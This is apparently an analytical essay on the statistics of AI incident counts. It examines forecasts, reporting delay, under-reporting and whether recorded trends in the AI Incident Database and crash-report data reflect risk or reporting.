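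Abraham and colleagues fitted a six-state model to the driverless-car series, using a normal distribution for the counts in each state. The model has 42 parameters (6 means, 6 variances and 30 transition probabilities) for 75 incidents. The fit broke down because the monthly counts take only five values, from 0 to 4, and a normal curve centred exactly on one of them can become ever narrower and taller. This raises the likelihood without limit, but the increase reflects only the fact that counts are whole numbers. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they kept six states to match the six phases of their public-health framework. They suggest a Poisson version for future work, which would avoid the collapse, but 75 incidents would still be too few for six states.

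### A forecast of AI incidents to 2030

In November 2025, a group of forecasters used AIID data to predict that the number of recorded incidents a year would be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030. They fitted a Poisson regression to yearly totals, let the growth rate change in 2021, and gave recent years more weight. Their median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, or about 44% a year, and the 90% interval for 2030 is about 1,250 to 2,500.

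The multiples of 6 and 11 come from dividing that interval by 215, which the forecasters give as the figure for 2025, but their table lists 215 as the total for 2024. The 2025 total was higher, since Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Dividing by the forecasters' median forecast for 2025 instead gives multiples of 4 and 8.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the actual total for 2025 at 362 incidents, so the forecast was too low in its first year. The report's figure of 233 incidents for 2024 shows that the two sources count slightly differently. Allowing for that, the shortfall was about 10%. The interval for 2030 is about 3.5 to 7 times the 2025 total.

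The forecasters tested the method on 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time using only data from earlier years. It predicted 91, 120 and 204 incidents, and the actual totals were 98, 149 and 215. Its average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a simple baseline that scaled up the average of the previous three years. But the baseline was closer in both 2022 and 2023, so the method's lower average error comes entirely from 2024.

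This is weak support for a forecast five years ahead, because each test covered only one year ahead. The forecasters also chose the bend after seeing counts rise from around 2021. In the test for 2022, the model had no data on growth after the bend. The forecasters also widened the prediction intervals until they contained all three totals. Even without that adjustment, intervals that cover only 60% of years would contain all three about one time in five.

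Some of the predicted growth comes from the method's rules. In the simulation, the number of incidents in each category can't fall from one year to the next, so the total can't fall either. The forecasters acknowledge that they assume indefinite growth, whereas incidents would probably level off once AI reached full adoption. They also leave out the effects of future policy.

They also say that they are forecasting recorded incidents rather than harm, and that one person compiled half of the reports in the data. Stanford HAI says that human review slows additions. In 2025 the editors recorded about one incident a day, and they would have to record more than five a day to reach the median forecast for 2030. If the main contributor stopped, the recorded total could drop sharply even if the number of people harmed stayed the same.

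The bend may likewise reflect a change in how incidents were collected. The AIID launched in 2020, so contributors had to add most earlier incidents in retrospect but could add later ones as the news broke. That change would make recorded incidents grow faster from 2021 even if the rate of harm from AI systems had grown steadily throughout.

The results seem more useful for planning how many editors the AIID will need than for planning regulators' oversight capacity, which is the use the forecasters expect.

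### Trends credited to the wrong cause

Time is the only explanatory variable in the forecast's model of yearly totals, so its coefficient includes the effects of everything that grew over the period, including the number of AI users and the effort of contributors. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias. Adding some of the causes to the model doesn't fully solve the problem, because their coefficients then include the effects of any related causes left out.

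*Incorporating Anthropogenic Influences into Fire Probability Models* (Mann, Batllori and colleagues, 2016) measured this error for wildfires in California. People start about 95% of the state's fires, yet many fire models include only climate and terrain. Mann and colleagues divided the state into cells of about one square kilometre and fitted a zero-inflated negative binomial model to the number of fires in each cell from 1976 to 2000. They compared a version that used only natural variables with one that added housing density, distance to towns and campsites, and public ownership of land.

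Without the human variables, the climate coefficients were 24% larger on average. Houses and campsites are more common in some of California's climates than in others, so the model without these variables attributed some of the fires that people caused to climate. The estimated effect of lightning on the chance of an excess zero even changed sign. In Southern California's suburbs next to wild land, human variables explained about half of the fires.

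The 24% refers to the coefficients. The error in predicted fires may be larger or smaller, because the model includes squared terms that partly cancel the main effects. The model also compares places rather than years, so the mistake creates a false trend only when someone uses the coefficients to project fires under a future climate. Mann and colleagues predict that the burned area will grow by 2% to 5% by 2050, and suggest that some earlier, much higher projections for the state may reflect this bias.

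The error is easier to make with AI incidents because most of the possible causes have grown together. Over the past few years, AI models have become more capable, more people have used them, and journalists have written more about them. A statistical model can separate the effects of houses and dry hillsides because these vary from place to place, but the possible causes of AI incidents hardly vary separately in a single yearly series.

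### Deepfakes, GitHub stars and Google searches

Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of the incidents in the AIID, according to MIT's online timeline. Abraham and colleagues tried to separate the causes of growth for one large group of these, deepfakes. They counted 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and fitted a negative binomial model:

log(μ) = log(exposure) + a + b × t + c × t² + d × search interest

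Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so exposure is based on the GitHub stars of eight deepfake tools, with each star losing half its weight every 24 months. Search interest is Google's monthly index for the word "deepfake". The paper then compares the actual counts with the model's predictions, calls the difference "excess risk", and uses PELT to look for breaks in it.

Stars are a rough measure of use. A programmer can star a tool without ever running it, and someone who makes a deepfake on a commercial website isn't counted. From February to September 2025, the AIID gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in any period PELT found, but the excess risk was close to average because the number of stars had grown too. The paper does not establish whether deepfakes had become less risky or the stars had merely grown faster than the incidents.

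The adjustment for searches is harder to defend. It assumes that attention leads people to find and report more incidents, which is surely true to some extent, but incidents also cause searches. The paper mentions the sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift in January 2024, which drew worldwide attention. When incidents drive searches, adjusting for searches removes some of the incidents the model is supposed to detect.

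Adjusting for searches can hide a real increase in risk. In the model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches, about 24 points on a scale of 100, multiplies the expected count by 1.88. Suppose the actual number of harmful deepfakes doubles in some month and the news pushes searches up by that amount. The model then attributes 88% growth to attention and estimates that risk rose by only 6%. The adjustment would be correct if attention had caused all of the extra records, but the counts and searches would be the same in both cases, so the data can't distinguish them. The estimate of 1.88 is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 0.85 to 4.2.

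Using the previous month's searches would help a little, since this month's incidents can't have caused them. A better test would use a rise in attention that incidents didn't cause, such as one following a popular film about deepfakes. Neither approach removes the problem if incidents and publicity keep increasing each other for months.

Abraham and colleagues' main result is a break in March 2022, after which excess risk stayed above its earlier level for 43 months. They found a lasting shift under all the settings they tried, but its date varied. With a lower penalty, PELT detects breaks in October 2021 and January 2023 but not in March 2022. With other half-lives for the stars, the main break falls in February 2022. The same check with the original half-life and penalty puts it in September 2021, which doesn't match the main result. They link the March 2022 break to the release of the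 face-swapping tools Roop and FaceFusion, but both tools appear to date from 2023.

The early part of the series is weak evidence for any of these dates. Before March 2022 the AIID had only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so most months had none. Excess risk is the logarithm of the actual count divided by the predicted count, which is undefined when the actual count is zero. The calculation has to substitute another number in those months, and that number partly determines how low the early level looks.

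The dispersion setting raises another doubt. The authors found that 0.5 fitted best, with a log likelihood about 12 higher than 1.5, but they used 1.5 because the better fit left too little variation for PELT to work on. They report that the shift also appears with 0.5.

The same scarcity affects their test of policies, which compares the three months before each policy with the three months after. They credit a TikTok policy of August 2020 with a large, statistically significant fall in risk. At the incident rate of that time, each three-month window would contain fewer than one incident on average, so the result depends on one or two incidents, or on changes in stars and searches.

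Recorded deepfake incidents clearly rose after 2022, from an average of 0.3 a month to 6.5. We can't tell from the model how much of that rise came from an increase in harm per deepfake made.

### Reporting delay

The newest months in a database are always incomplete, because some incidents reach it long after they happen. Any of the models above will mistake this gap for a falling rate, and PELT may report a break near the end of the series. The usual correction, called nowcasting, divides each month's count by the share of its records expected to have arrived:

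corrected count = records so far / share expected by now

For driverless cars, Abraham and colleagues describe the delay between an incident and its report with a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the delay follows a normal distribution. In log days, its mean μ is 2.84 and its standard deviation σ is 2.59. (This μ is unrelated to the expected count.) The share that arrives within d days is

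Φ((log(d) − 2.84) / 2.59)

where Φ (phi) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. Half of the reports arrive within 17 days, 59% within 30 days, 82% within 180 days and 88% within a year.

Incidents from late in a month have had less time to be reported than earlier ones, so the latest month is less complete than the 30-day figure suggests. The table assumes 30-day months and a constant 10 incidents a month that will eventually be reported.

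| Month | Share arrived by today | Records so far | Multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 44% | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Second latest | 64% | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Third latest | 71% | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Sixth latest | 81% | 8.1 | 1.2 |
| Twelfth latest | 88% | 8.8 | 1.1 |

The incident rate is constant in this example, but the number of recorded incidents appears to halve over a year, with most of the fall in the last three months. The same drop would appear whenever someone checked the database.

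The correction also magnifies random variation. If the latest month has 2 records, the corrected count is 4.5, and the exact Poisson interval widens from 0.24–7.22 to 0.5–16. A month with no records stays at zero, whatever the share. It is safer to keep the raw count in the regression and add the logarithm of the expected share as a second offset, so that the model accounts for how little information the latest months contain.

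All of this depends on the delay distribution, and the one for driverless cars fits long delays poorly. A log-normal distribution with these parameters has a mean of e^(2.84 + 2.59²/2), or about 490 days, while the observed mean is 170 days. Abraham and colleagues discard delays of more than five years as invalid, but applying the same cut to the model lowers its mean to about 110 days, which is below the observed mean.

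The correction period raises the same doubt. It covers only the last six months, on the grounds that 95% of observed delays are shorter than that. Under the fitted distribution, only 82% are, and the period would have to be more than three years long to cover 95%.

Very long delays aren't necessarily errors. In mid-2026, the AIID's editor added a wrongful arrest from June 2021, about five years after it happened. Dropping such cases makes the database look complete sooner than it is.

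Delays can also change. Deepfake incidents from before 2019 often took years to appear, whereas those since 2021 have a median delay of one day and a mean of 17 days. Some of this drop is real, since more people now watch for deepfakes, but the recent figures are also too low because an incident from 2024 that will take five years to surface isn't in the data yet. If an analyst estimates delays from recent incidents without allowing for the missing slow ones, the correction for delay will be too small.

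Abraham and colleagues allow the latest month of the deepfake series to be corrected by a factor of up to five, but a factor that high would contradict their own figures. If half of incidents are reported within a day, about half of the latest month's incidents must already have been reported, so the factor should be no more than about two.

A simpler method is to compare months at the same age, for example by counting only records added within 90 days of each incident. This needs no delay model, but it does need the date each record entered the database. The AIID's weekly snapshots, which go back to March 2021, make it possible to find that date. The comparison is fair only if editors worked at the same speed throughout, since faster editing would put more records inside the 90 days.

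## Why a change in reporting looks like a change in risk

Correcting for reporting delay accounts for incidents that haven't been recorded yet, but not for incidents that never will be. If the share of incidents that are never recorded changes over time, the change will appear in a count model as a rise or fall in risk, and the model will fit the data just as well as if the risk had really changed.

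### What thinning does to a Poisson count

Suppose the number of events in a month follows a Poisson distribution with mean E × λ, and each event becomes a record with probability p, independently of the others. A month with k records could have had k events, or k + 1, or any larger number. The probability of k records adds up all these cases:

P(k records) = sum over all n ≥ k of P(n events) × C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

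C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n events reach the database. After we insert the Poisson formula for P(n events), the terms for the lost events add up to e^((1 − p)Eλ), which leaves

P(k records) = (pEλ)^k × e^(−pEλ) / k!

The number of recorded events also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean p × E × λ. Statisticians call this random loss of events thinning. The number of missing events follows a Poisson distribution too, with mean (1 − p) × E × λ, as Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018) note in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, which deals with unreported tuberculosis in Brazil. For given values of E, λ and p, the number missing doesn't depend on the number recorded, so a month with many records is no more likely to have many missing events than a month with few.

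Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(expected records) = log(E) + log(λ) + log(p)

The trend in the records is therefore the sum of the trends in exposure, rate and reporting. An offset removes the exposure trend if the exposure figures are good. The time coefficient b then measures the combined growth of λ and p, and the counts don't show how much of that growth comes from each.

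Estimates of the level of risk have the same problem. The AIID's driverless-car series averages 0.586 records a month. That average fits 0.586 events a month if every event is recorded, 5.86 if one in ten is, or 58.6 if one in a hundred is, and the data are equally likely in all three cases. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021) point out in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* that one solution is always available, in which the recording probability p equals one.

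A low p doesn't distort a trend if p stays constant, and neither does a constant percentage error in exposure. Mengesha and colleagues argue from this that trends are more robust than levels, because stable biases cancel out. They are right about stable biases, but we can't tell from the counts whether a bias is stable.

### The other count models

More complicated models don't escape the problem. Thinning changes their parameters but leaves each model in the same family.

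| Model for the events | Model for the records |
|---|---|
| Poisson with mean μ | Poisson with mean pμ |
| Negative binomial with mean μ and dispersion r | Negative binomial with mean pμ and the same r |
| Zero-inflated Poisson with π and μ | Zero-inflated Poisson with the same π, and pμ in place of μ |
| Poisson hurdle with q and μ | Poisson hurdle with q × (1 − e^(−pμ)) / (1 − e^(−μ)) in place of q, and pμ in place of μ |

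In the negative binomial model, the number of events follows a Poisson distribution with mean μG, given the random factor G. The number of records then follows a Poisson distribution with mean pμG. Both use the same G, so r is the same for events and records.

In the zero-inflated model, under-reporting doesn't change π, because a month that was certain to have no events has none to leave out. It does increase the number of chance zeros. In the earlier example of 1,000 cell-months with π = 0.6 and μ = 1.5, there were 689 months without a fire. If only 40% of fires were recorded, about 820 months would appear to have none, but 600 of them would still be certain zeros.

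The hurdle model has no separate category for counts that are certain to be zero, so its chance of a positive count, q, has to fall. In the same example, q drops from 31% to 18%.

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the counts could have come from a given family of distributions. The thinned counts come from the same family as the events, so the test can't distinguish a change in p from a change in risk. Residuals, the number of zeros and likelihood comparisons can't either, because they depend on the same distribution.

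### When events don't reach the database independently

These results assume that each event has the same chance of being recorded within a month, regardless of whether other events are recorded. Real databases often break this assumption, and the effects look like properties of the events themselves.

Suppose 12 events happen in an average month and follow a Poisson distribution exactly. The editors record 10% of them in half of the months and 40% in the other half. The records average 3 a month, but their variance is

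3 + 12² × 0.15² = 6.24

where 0.15 is the standard deviation of p. A negative binomial fitted to these records would give an r of about 2.8, which a reader might take as evidence of unmeasured differences in danger. In fact, the only thing that varied was the editors' work.

If the editors instead record 25% of events in most months but nothing in one month in five, about 24% of months will be empty, compared with 5% under steady recording. A zero-inflated model will correctly estimate π at about 0.2, but here π measures only how often the editors stopped work.

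Events can also enter the database in groups. When the AIID's editor searched for incidents in Kosovo, finding one made others more likely to follow, which adds to the overdispersion. Limited editing time has the opposite effect. If the editors can process only 30 cases a month, busy months will have about 30 records however many events there were, and the counts may vary less than a Poisson distribution predicts.

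### A significant rise in which nothing happened

Suppose an AI product causes 144 serious incidents in each of two years, with the same amount of use. The database records 10% of them in the first year and 25% in the second. This increase in p doesn't require a large change at any one step. If p is the product of six equal filters, the share of cases each filter lets through has to rise from 68% to 79%.

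The expected numbers of records are 14.4 and 36, so suppose the database has 14 and 36. The usual regression is

log(expected records) = a + b × second year

where "second year" is 0 for the first year and 1 for the second. The estimate of b is log(36/14) = 0.94, which gives a rate ratio of about 2.6. The standard error of b is √(1/14 + 1/36) = 0.315, so the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.4 to 4.8. If the expected number of records had been the same in both years, a split this uneven would occur only about three times in 1,000.

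The arithmetic is correct, and 2.6 is a good estimate of the factor by which expected records grew, which was 2.5, but it is a mistake to call this growth in risk. We could not detect the mistake from the monthly counts. They have means of 1.2 and 3, so we should expect about four months with no records in the first year and one or none in the second. We should expect the same if the number of events had risen from 144 to 360 and reporting had stayed at 10%.

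Collecting more data makes this worse. The table repeats the calculation for larger numbers of events, using the expected numbers of records.

| Events in each year | Expected records | Estimated rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 14.4 and 36 | 2.5 | 1.4 to 4.6 |
| 1,440 | 144 and 360 | 2.5 | 2.1 to 3.0 |
| 14,400 | 1,440 and 3,600 | 2.5 | 2.35 to 2.66 |

In every row, the true risk ratio is 1. The interval measures only chance variation in the records. That variation shrinks as the counts grow, but the error from reporting stays the same size. With 144 events a year, about five out of six repetitions would produce an interval that excludes 1, and with 1,440, practically all would.

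### An improvement that disappears

An increase in reporting can also hide a fall in the risk per use. Suppose that use of the product triples, the risk per use halves, and reporting again rises from 10% to 25%. The number of events rises from 144 to 216, and the number of records from about 14 to 54.

The raw count has nearly quadrupled. An analyst with perfect exposure figures would divide that increase by the threefold growth in exposure and get a rate ratio of 1.3, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 2.3. The true ratio is 0.5, which is outside the interval, but the analyst would naturally conclude that the risk hasn't clearly changed.

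Something similar may have happened with chatbots and self-harm, where the AIID's individual cases rose from two in 2024 to six in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that relevant conversations tripled and that the share that were harmful fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level. If both estimates are right, the reporting rate must have risen by a factor of about 1.8, because 3 × 0.56 × 1.8 is about 3. This is only an illustration, because two and six cases are too few to establish a threefold rise and the harmful share is uncertain.

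Mengesha and colleagues also simulated the uncertainty in their estimates. The risk per conversation fell while use grew in 59% of the simulations, and the risk rose in 10%. The remaining 32% had no clear classification. These percentages depend on margins of error the researchers chose by judgement, a factor of two for harm and 1.5 for exposure.

### Is reporting rising or falling?

A recorded rise in incidents exaggerates the real rise if reporting increased and understates it if reporting fell. The AIID's count grew by 55% from 2024 to 2025. If p, the share of events that get recorded, rose by half over that year, the number of events grew by only 4%, but if p fell by half, the number of events tripled.

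Public attention may increase reporting. Most AIID contributors submit articles they happen to read, so more journalism about AI gives them more to submit. People who have read about a type of harm are also more likely to recognise it when it happens to them. Abraham and colleagues adjust their deepfake model for public attention using Google searches, but they assume that the bursts of coverage after fatal driverless-car crashes are too brief to bias their driverless-car data. They warn that without much more context, incident reports will probably lead people to think AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common.

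Databases can create some of this attention themselves. Abraham and colleagues describe a 2026 AIID blog post that said deepfake fraud had become a "default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, a group that includes insurers and AI researchers, take the opposite view in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents. They accept that attention brings in more reports, but argue that single incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine. They suspect that this growing under-reporting "heavily dominates" the effect of attention.

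The share of incidents that enter a database, p, could plausibly fall over time. Mengesha and colleagues list novelty among the features that make an incident likely to be recorded, and novelty wears off. AI is also spreading inside companies, which have reasons not to disclose their failures. The AIID's editors can also add only a limited number of cases. If the number of incidents grows fivefold while the editors keep adding one a day, p falls by 80% even if nobody loses interest.

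However, Trout and colleagues don't measure the decline. They cite Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues, who give good reasons to think that many incidents go unrecorded. That doesn't show that the unrecorded share is growing, and neither paper measures how it has changed.

Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting has grown, which also weakens one of their own findings. They built an index of incidents from AIID records, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. It grew 3.8-fold from 2023 to 2025, while their index of AI use grew 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They think this probably reflects more reliable technology and more experienced users, though they call the data too noisy for strong conclusions. If under-reporting grew as much as they suspect, missing records explain some of that fall. They would explain all of it if the share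 of incidents that get reported had dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level.

Disclosures by AI companies may err in the other direction, because a company that invests more in detection finds more violations. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, almost as fast as the number of messages, which grew 5.8-fold. Trout and colleagues point out that better detection could produce this pattern even if the harm per message was falling.

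In a test that left out one or two data series at a time, the ratio fell in 44 of 45 combinations, so the result doesn't depend on one odd series. The test does little to rule out a change in reporting, because a decline in reporting that affected most of the series would produce the same result.

Both sides may be right about different incidents. Lawsuits have probably made a suicide linked to a chatbot more likely to reach the news than it was in 2023, while a robotaxi's scraped bumper has probably become less newsworthy. The overall trend in reporting across a database would then depend on its mix of incidents.

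### Two explanations with the same likelihood

Economists have studied this problem since at least 1993, when Winkelmann and Zimmermann introduced the Poisson-logit model. It gives risk and reporting separate equations:

expected records = e^(a + b × x) × 1 / (1 + e^(−(c + d × w)))

The first part is the expected number of events, which depends on x. The second is the reporting probability, which depends on w. Each of x and w can stand for several variables. Researchers have used the model for absence from work, tuberculosis and traffic accidents.

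This approach can fail to separate risk from reporting. *Identification issues in models for underreported counts* (Papadopoulos and Santos Silva, 2008) shows that if the same variables can affect both parts, every solution has a mirror image with exactly the same likelihood. The mirror image replaces p with 1 − p and multiplies the number of events by the odds of reporting, p / (1 − p). The table shows this for the example with 144 events.

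| | Events, first year | Events, second year | Reporting, first year | Reporting, second year | Expected records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 144 | 144 | 10% | 25% | 14.4 and 36 |
| Mirror image | 16 | 48 | 90% | 75% | 14.4 and 36 |

The counts fit both the original history, in which risk is constant and reporting improves, and its mirror image, in which risk triples and reporting gets worse. Fitting this model to the counts therefore can't settle the dispute about attention and familiarity. With only two years of data, many other histories fit too. A long series could rule out most of those if the logistic formula were exactly right, but it could never rule out the mirror image.

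Papadopoulos and Santos Silva show how easily this can mislead in practice. They refitted a published model of job offers to data on 1,962 German men. The data included only the offers the men accepted, so acceptance corresponds to reporting. In the published solution, education slightly reduces the number of offers and makes men much more likely to accept one. In a second, nearly opposite solution, education greatly increases the number of offers and makes men less likely to accept one. The second solution fits very slightly better, with a log likelihood of −2,039.1 compared with −2,039.4. The model did include a variable that affected only acceptance, being single, but its effect was too weak to distinguish the two solutions.

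### Assumptions that seem to reveal p

Some models can estimate reporting from the counts alone, but only by assuming something about the events that the records can't confirm.

The simplest assumption is that the same number of events happens every month. The variance of the records is then 1 − p times their mean, where p is the probability that an event is reported, so p can be calculated from the two. For the AIID's driverless-car incidents by date of occurrence, the mean is 0.62 and the variance is 0.75, which gives a p of about −21%. *Models for Underreporting*, which deals with register data, notes that this kind of estimate fails when counts are overdispersed.

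Another option is a version of the negative binomial in which the variance of the events is proportional to their mean. After thinning, the variance of the records divided by their mean is 1 + δp, where δ (delta) is a constant. This ratio rises with more reporting but not with more risk. With δ = 4, an increase in reporting from 10% to 25% raises the ratio from 1.4 to 2.0. In the ordinary negative binomial with a fixed r, however, more reporting and more risk both raise the ratio. Any conclusion about which of them changed therefore depends on the version used, and Papadopoulos and Santos Silva warn that results obtained in this way are only as sound as the assumption about the variance.

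The reporting rate p may be easier to estimate from the records when events cause further events. In an epidemic, a week with many cases usually leads to another, and recording only some of the cases weakens the correlation between the weekly counts. In one simple model, the true counts have a correlation of α between one period and the next, and α² two periods apart. The recorded counts have correlations of pα and pα². Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives p. If the recorded correlations are 0.20 and 0.16, for example, p is 0.04 / 0.16 = 25%.

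*Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025) uses dependence of this kind to reconstruct epidemics. Its simulations, with a reporting probability of 40%, show that an analyst who ignores under-reporting will misjudge how fast a disease spreads. Dividing every count by 0.4 corrects the average but makes the series look more erratic than the epidemic was, because a Poisson count divided by 0.4 has a variance 2.5 times its mean.

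*Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) points out that the method also needs the right model of how one period affects later ones. If cases also directly affect the period after next, the formula above gives the wrong p. Choosing this model is harder for AI incidents, because a successful deepfake scam may inspire others, while one robotaxi crash doesn't usually cause the next. Press interest can also last several months and produce correlated records from unrelated events.

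### Evidence that could separate risk from reporting

The most useful variable changes reporting but not risk. An editor's illness might qualify, or a war that pushes technology stories out of the news. If the number of new records falls during the illness or war, we can attribute the fall to reporting. Searches for "deepfake" don't qualify, because harmful deepfakes also lead people to search for the term.

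In the Poisson-logit model, a variable of this kind rules out the mirror image if its effect is strong enough. Knowing for certain that some variable raises reporting also rules it out. A variable that changes risk but not reporting is less useful. For driverless cars, rain might be such a variable, if journalists are equally likely to cover crashes in wet and dry weather. We could then estimate rain's effect on risk, but the mirror image would remain possible for the other variables.

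Even when a variable affects only reporting, estimating its effect takes plenty of data. Brennan and colleagues simulated sets of 50 observations in which one variable affected only risk and a second, unrelated variable affected only reporting. They simulated 5,000 sets for each strength of the reporting effect. At every strength they tested, the 95% range of the estimates included zero, so an analyst couldn't have told whether the second variable raised or lowered reporting. Each set had about 40 records on average, roughly half as many as the AIID's driverless-car series.

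Months in which an editor was ill can show how much illness reduces reporting, but not whether journalists gradually lost interest over five years. If they did, the model would still count the resulting drop in reports as a fall in risk.

Stoner and colleagues had a better starting point with tuberculosis. They used unemployment, crowding and other social conditions to explain the number of cases, and they used the speed of treatment, which reflects how well a local health programme is funded, to explain reporting. They warn that the researcher has to decide whether a variable explains cases or reporting, because the model can't determine this. They still needed outside information about the overall level of reporting. The World Health Organization had estimated from separate studies that Brazil detected 91% of cases in 2012, 84% in 2013 and 87% in 2014.

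Outside information can also come from a sample in which researchers know the true number of events. Dvorzak and Wagner (2016) use such validation data in *Sparse Bayesian modelling of underreported count data*. To estimate a trend, the analyst needs this information for both periods, but only enough to find the ratio of the two reporting probabilities. In the example with 144 events, a separate check showing that the reporting probability had risen 2.5-fold would reduce the rate ratio from 2.6 to 1.03. The 95% interval would run from about 0.55 to 1.9, or wider if the check was uncertain, so the rise would no longer be statistically significant.

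## What happened when AI incident reporting changed or could be checked

An analyst can't separate risk from reporting using only the counts from a single database, but other evidence is sometimes available. California requires reports of some of the crashes that journalists also cover, and NHTSA changed its reporting rules on a known date in June 2025. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were searching their own logs and had far more episodes under review than were publicly known.

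### News records and compulsory reports of driverless-car crashes

Abraham and colleagues compared the AIID's driverless-car incidents with the collision reports that companies filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID had 0 to 4 incidents a month, and the DMV had 0 to 22 collisions. (Two details in the paper don't fit together. Those dates span 74 months rather than the 85 it gives, and it also says that California received at least one report every month.)

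If the AIID captured a steady share of crashes, it should have gained more incidents in months with more collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Because news coverage can lag behind a crash, Abraham and colleagues also shifted one count against the other by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the AIID two months behind, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

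A correlation of 0.123 is less damning than it looks, because counts as small as the AIID's can't follow any other series closely. Suppose each month's AIID count followed a Poisson distribution with a mean exactly proportional to that month's DMV count. The expected correlation would be about

√(m × v² / (1 + m × v²))

where m is the average AIID count and v is the standard deviation of the DMV counts divided by their mean. The AIID averaged about 0.8 incidents a month from December 2020 to November 2024. If v is 0.5, which is plausible for counts between 0 and 22, the correlation would be about 0.4. The observed 0.123 should therefore be compared with 0.4 rather than with 1. For 74 months, its 95% interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.34. The AIID probably doesn't capture a steady share of California's collisions, but the evidence is weaker than the low correlation suggests.

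### Agreement on phases and changepoints

Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months of each series into six phases borrowed from public health, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion", using each month's count and recent trend. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa is therefore

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

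The method itself caused much of this disagreement. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the paper's 85 months, and the rules put every such month in the phase "no evidenced occurrence". California's series was never in that phase, so the two series could not agree in those months. Even perfect agreement in the other 39 months would have given a kappa of only 0.40. The series agreed in 13 of those 39 months, compared with about 8 expected by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.15 for those months, still a low value.

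Small changes in the rules can also change which phase a month falls in. Most AIID months with any incidents have exactly one, and a slightly different threshold moves 26 months of the full series between "endemic mitigated" and "endemic unmitigated".

The paper then ran the PELT algorithm on both series with the same penalty.

| Changepoint | AIID | California |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | No | Yes |
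| February 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| December 2021 | No | Yes |
| October 2022 | Yes | No |
| August 2023 | No | Yes |
| November 2024 | Yes | Yes |

The two shared dates are weak evidence that the AIID and Californian changepoints agree. All six dates fall a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests that the software tested only every fifth month, leaving 14 possible dates. If three AIID changepoints and five Californian ones were placed on those dates at random, about one would match on average, and two or more would match 27% of the time.

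### What the comparison can show

California's total includes minor collisions, while the AIID includes only publicised incidents, but from anywhere in the world. The AIID's driverless-car category also includes entries that aren't crashes, such as allegations in 2021 that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

Most of the compulsory reports describe minor contacts. In the federal data, Teoh and colleagues judged only about a fifth of driverless-car crashes possibly serious enough to report to the police. A database that included every serious crash in California and no minor ones could still correlate weakly with the DMV's monthly total.

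The AIID's monthly count is therefore a poor substitute for the number of collisions in California, but the comparison doesn't show that the AIID misses serious crashes. It would be fairer to compare only the Californian crashes with injuries in each source, although that would leave few AIID incidents.

The contrast was clearer when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars struck a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged the person about 20 feet (6 metres). According to Abraham and colleagues, Cruise's collision reports in California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, and PELT, a change-point detection algorithm, found a break within three months of the suspension.

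In the AIID, the average number of driverless-car incidents was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to a surge in media coverage. The rise was only about two incidents over six months, well within chance variation, so it is weak evidence that attention increased reporting. But the AIID count did not fall, even though one of California's two largest sources of collisions had almost disappeared.

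Reading the AIID's entries was more informative than counting them. Abraham and colleagues identified the main changes without using the Californian data: Waymo's first incident in the state in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. They already knew the industry's history, so this wasn't a blind test.

### The June 2025 change to NHTSA's rules

NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order in 2021 and amended it in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The last amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. Some definitions, including that of a crash, have not changed. NHTSA also kept the rule that the system must have been on within 30 seconds of the crash, partly because changing the window could make trends harder to compare with those under earlier versions of the order. Several of the changes NHTSA did make affect the number of records.

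| Change in June 2025 | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Minor driverless-car crashes are reportable only if damage will probably exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the driverless car struck something | Fewer records, mainly of other vehicles bumping a stationary car |
| A tow-away alone no longer makes a Level 2 crash reportable | Fewer Level 2 records |
| Usually only one company reports each crash | Fewer reports of the same crashes |
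| Companies update a report only when they have new information | Fewer reports of the same crashes |
| Companies no longer file a monthly report when they have no crashes to report | Months without a report become harder to interpret |

The damage threshold affects records of crashes in which the automated vehicle was standing still. Wiacek found that these made up about 60% of earlier crashes with the system engaged, although some caused enough damage or injury to remain reportable.

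Fewer duplicates can reduce the number of reports even if companies still report every crash. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports of 977 separate incidents. One report per incident would have reduced the total by 42%. The actual drop will be smaller, because companies must still file updates when they learn something new.

Under the old rules, a company with no crashes in a month had to file a report confirming that. This is no longer required, so a month without a report can mean either that the company had no crashes or that it failed to report them. NHTSA checks police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints for missing cases, which should catch some of these failures.

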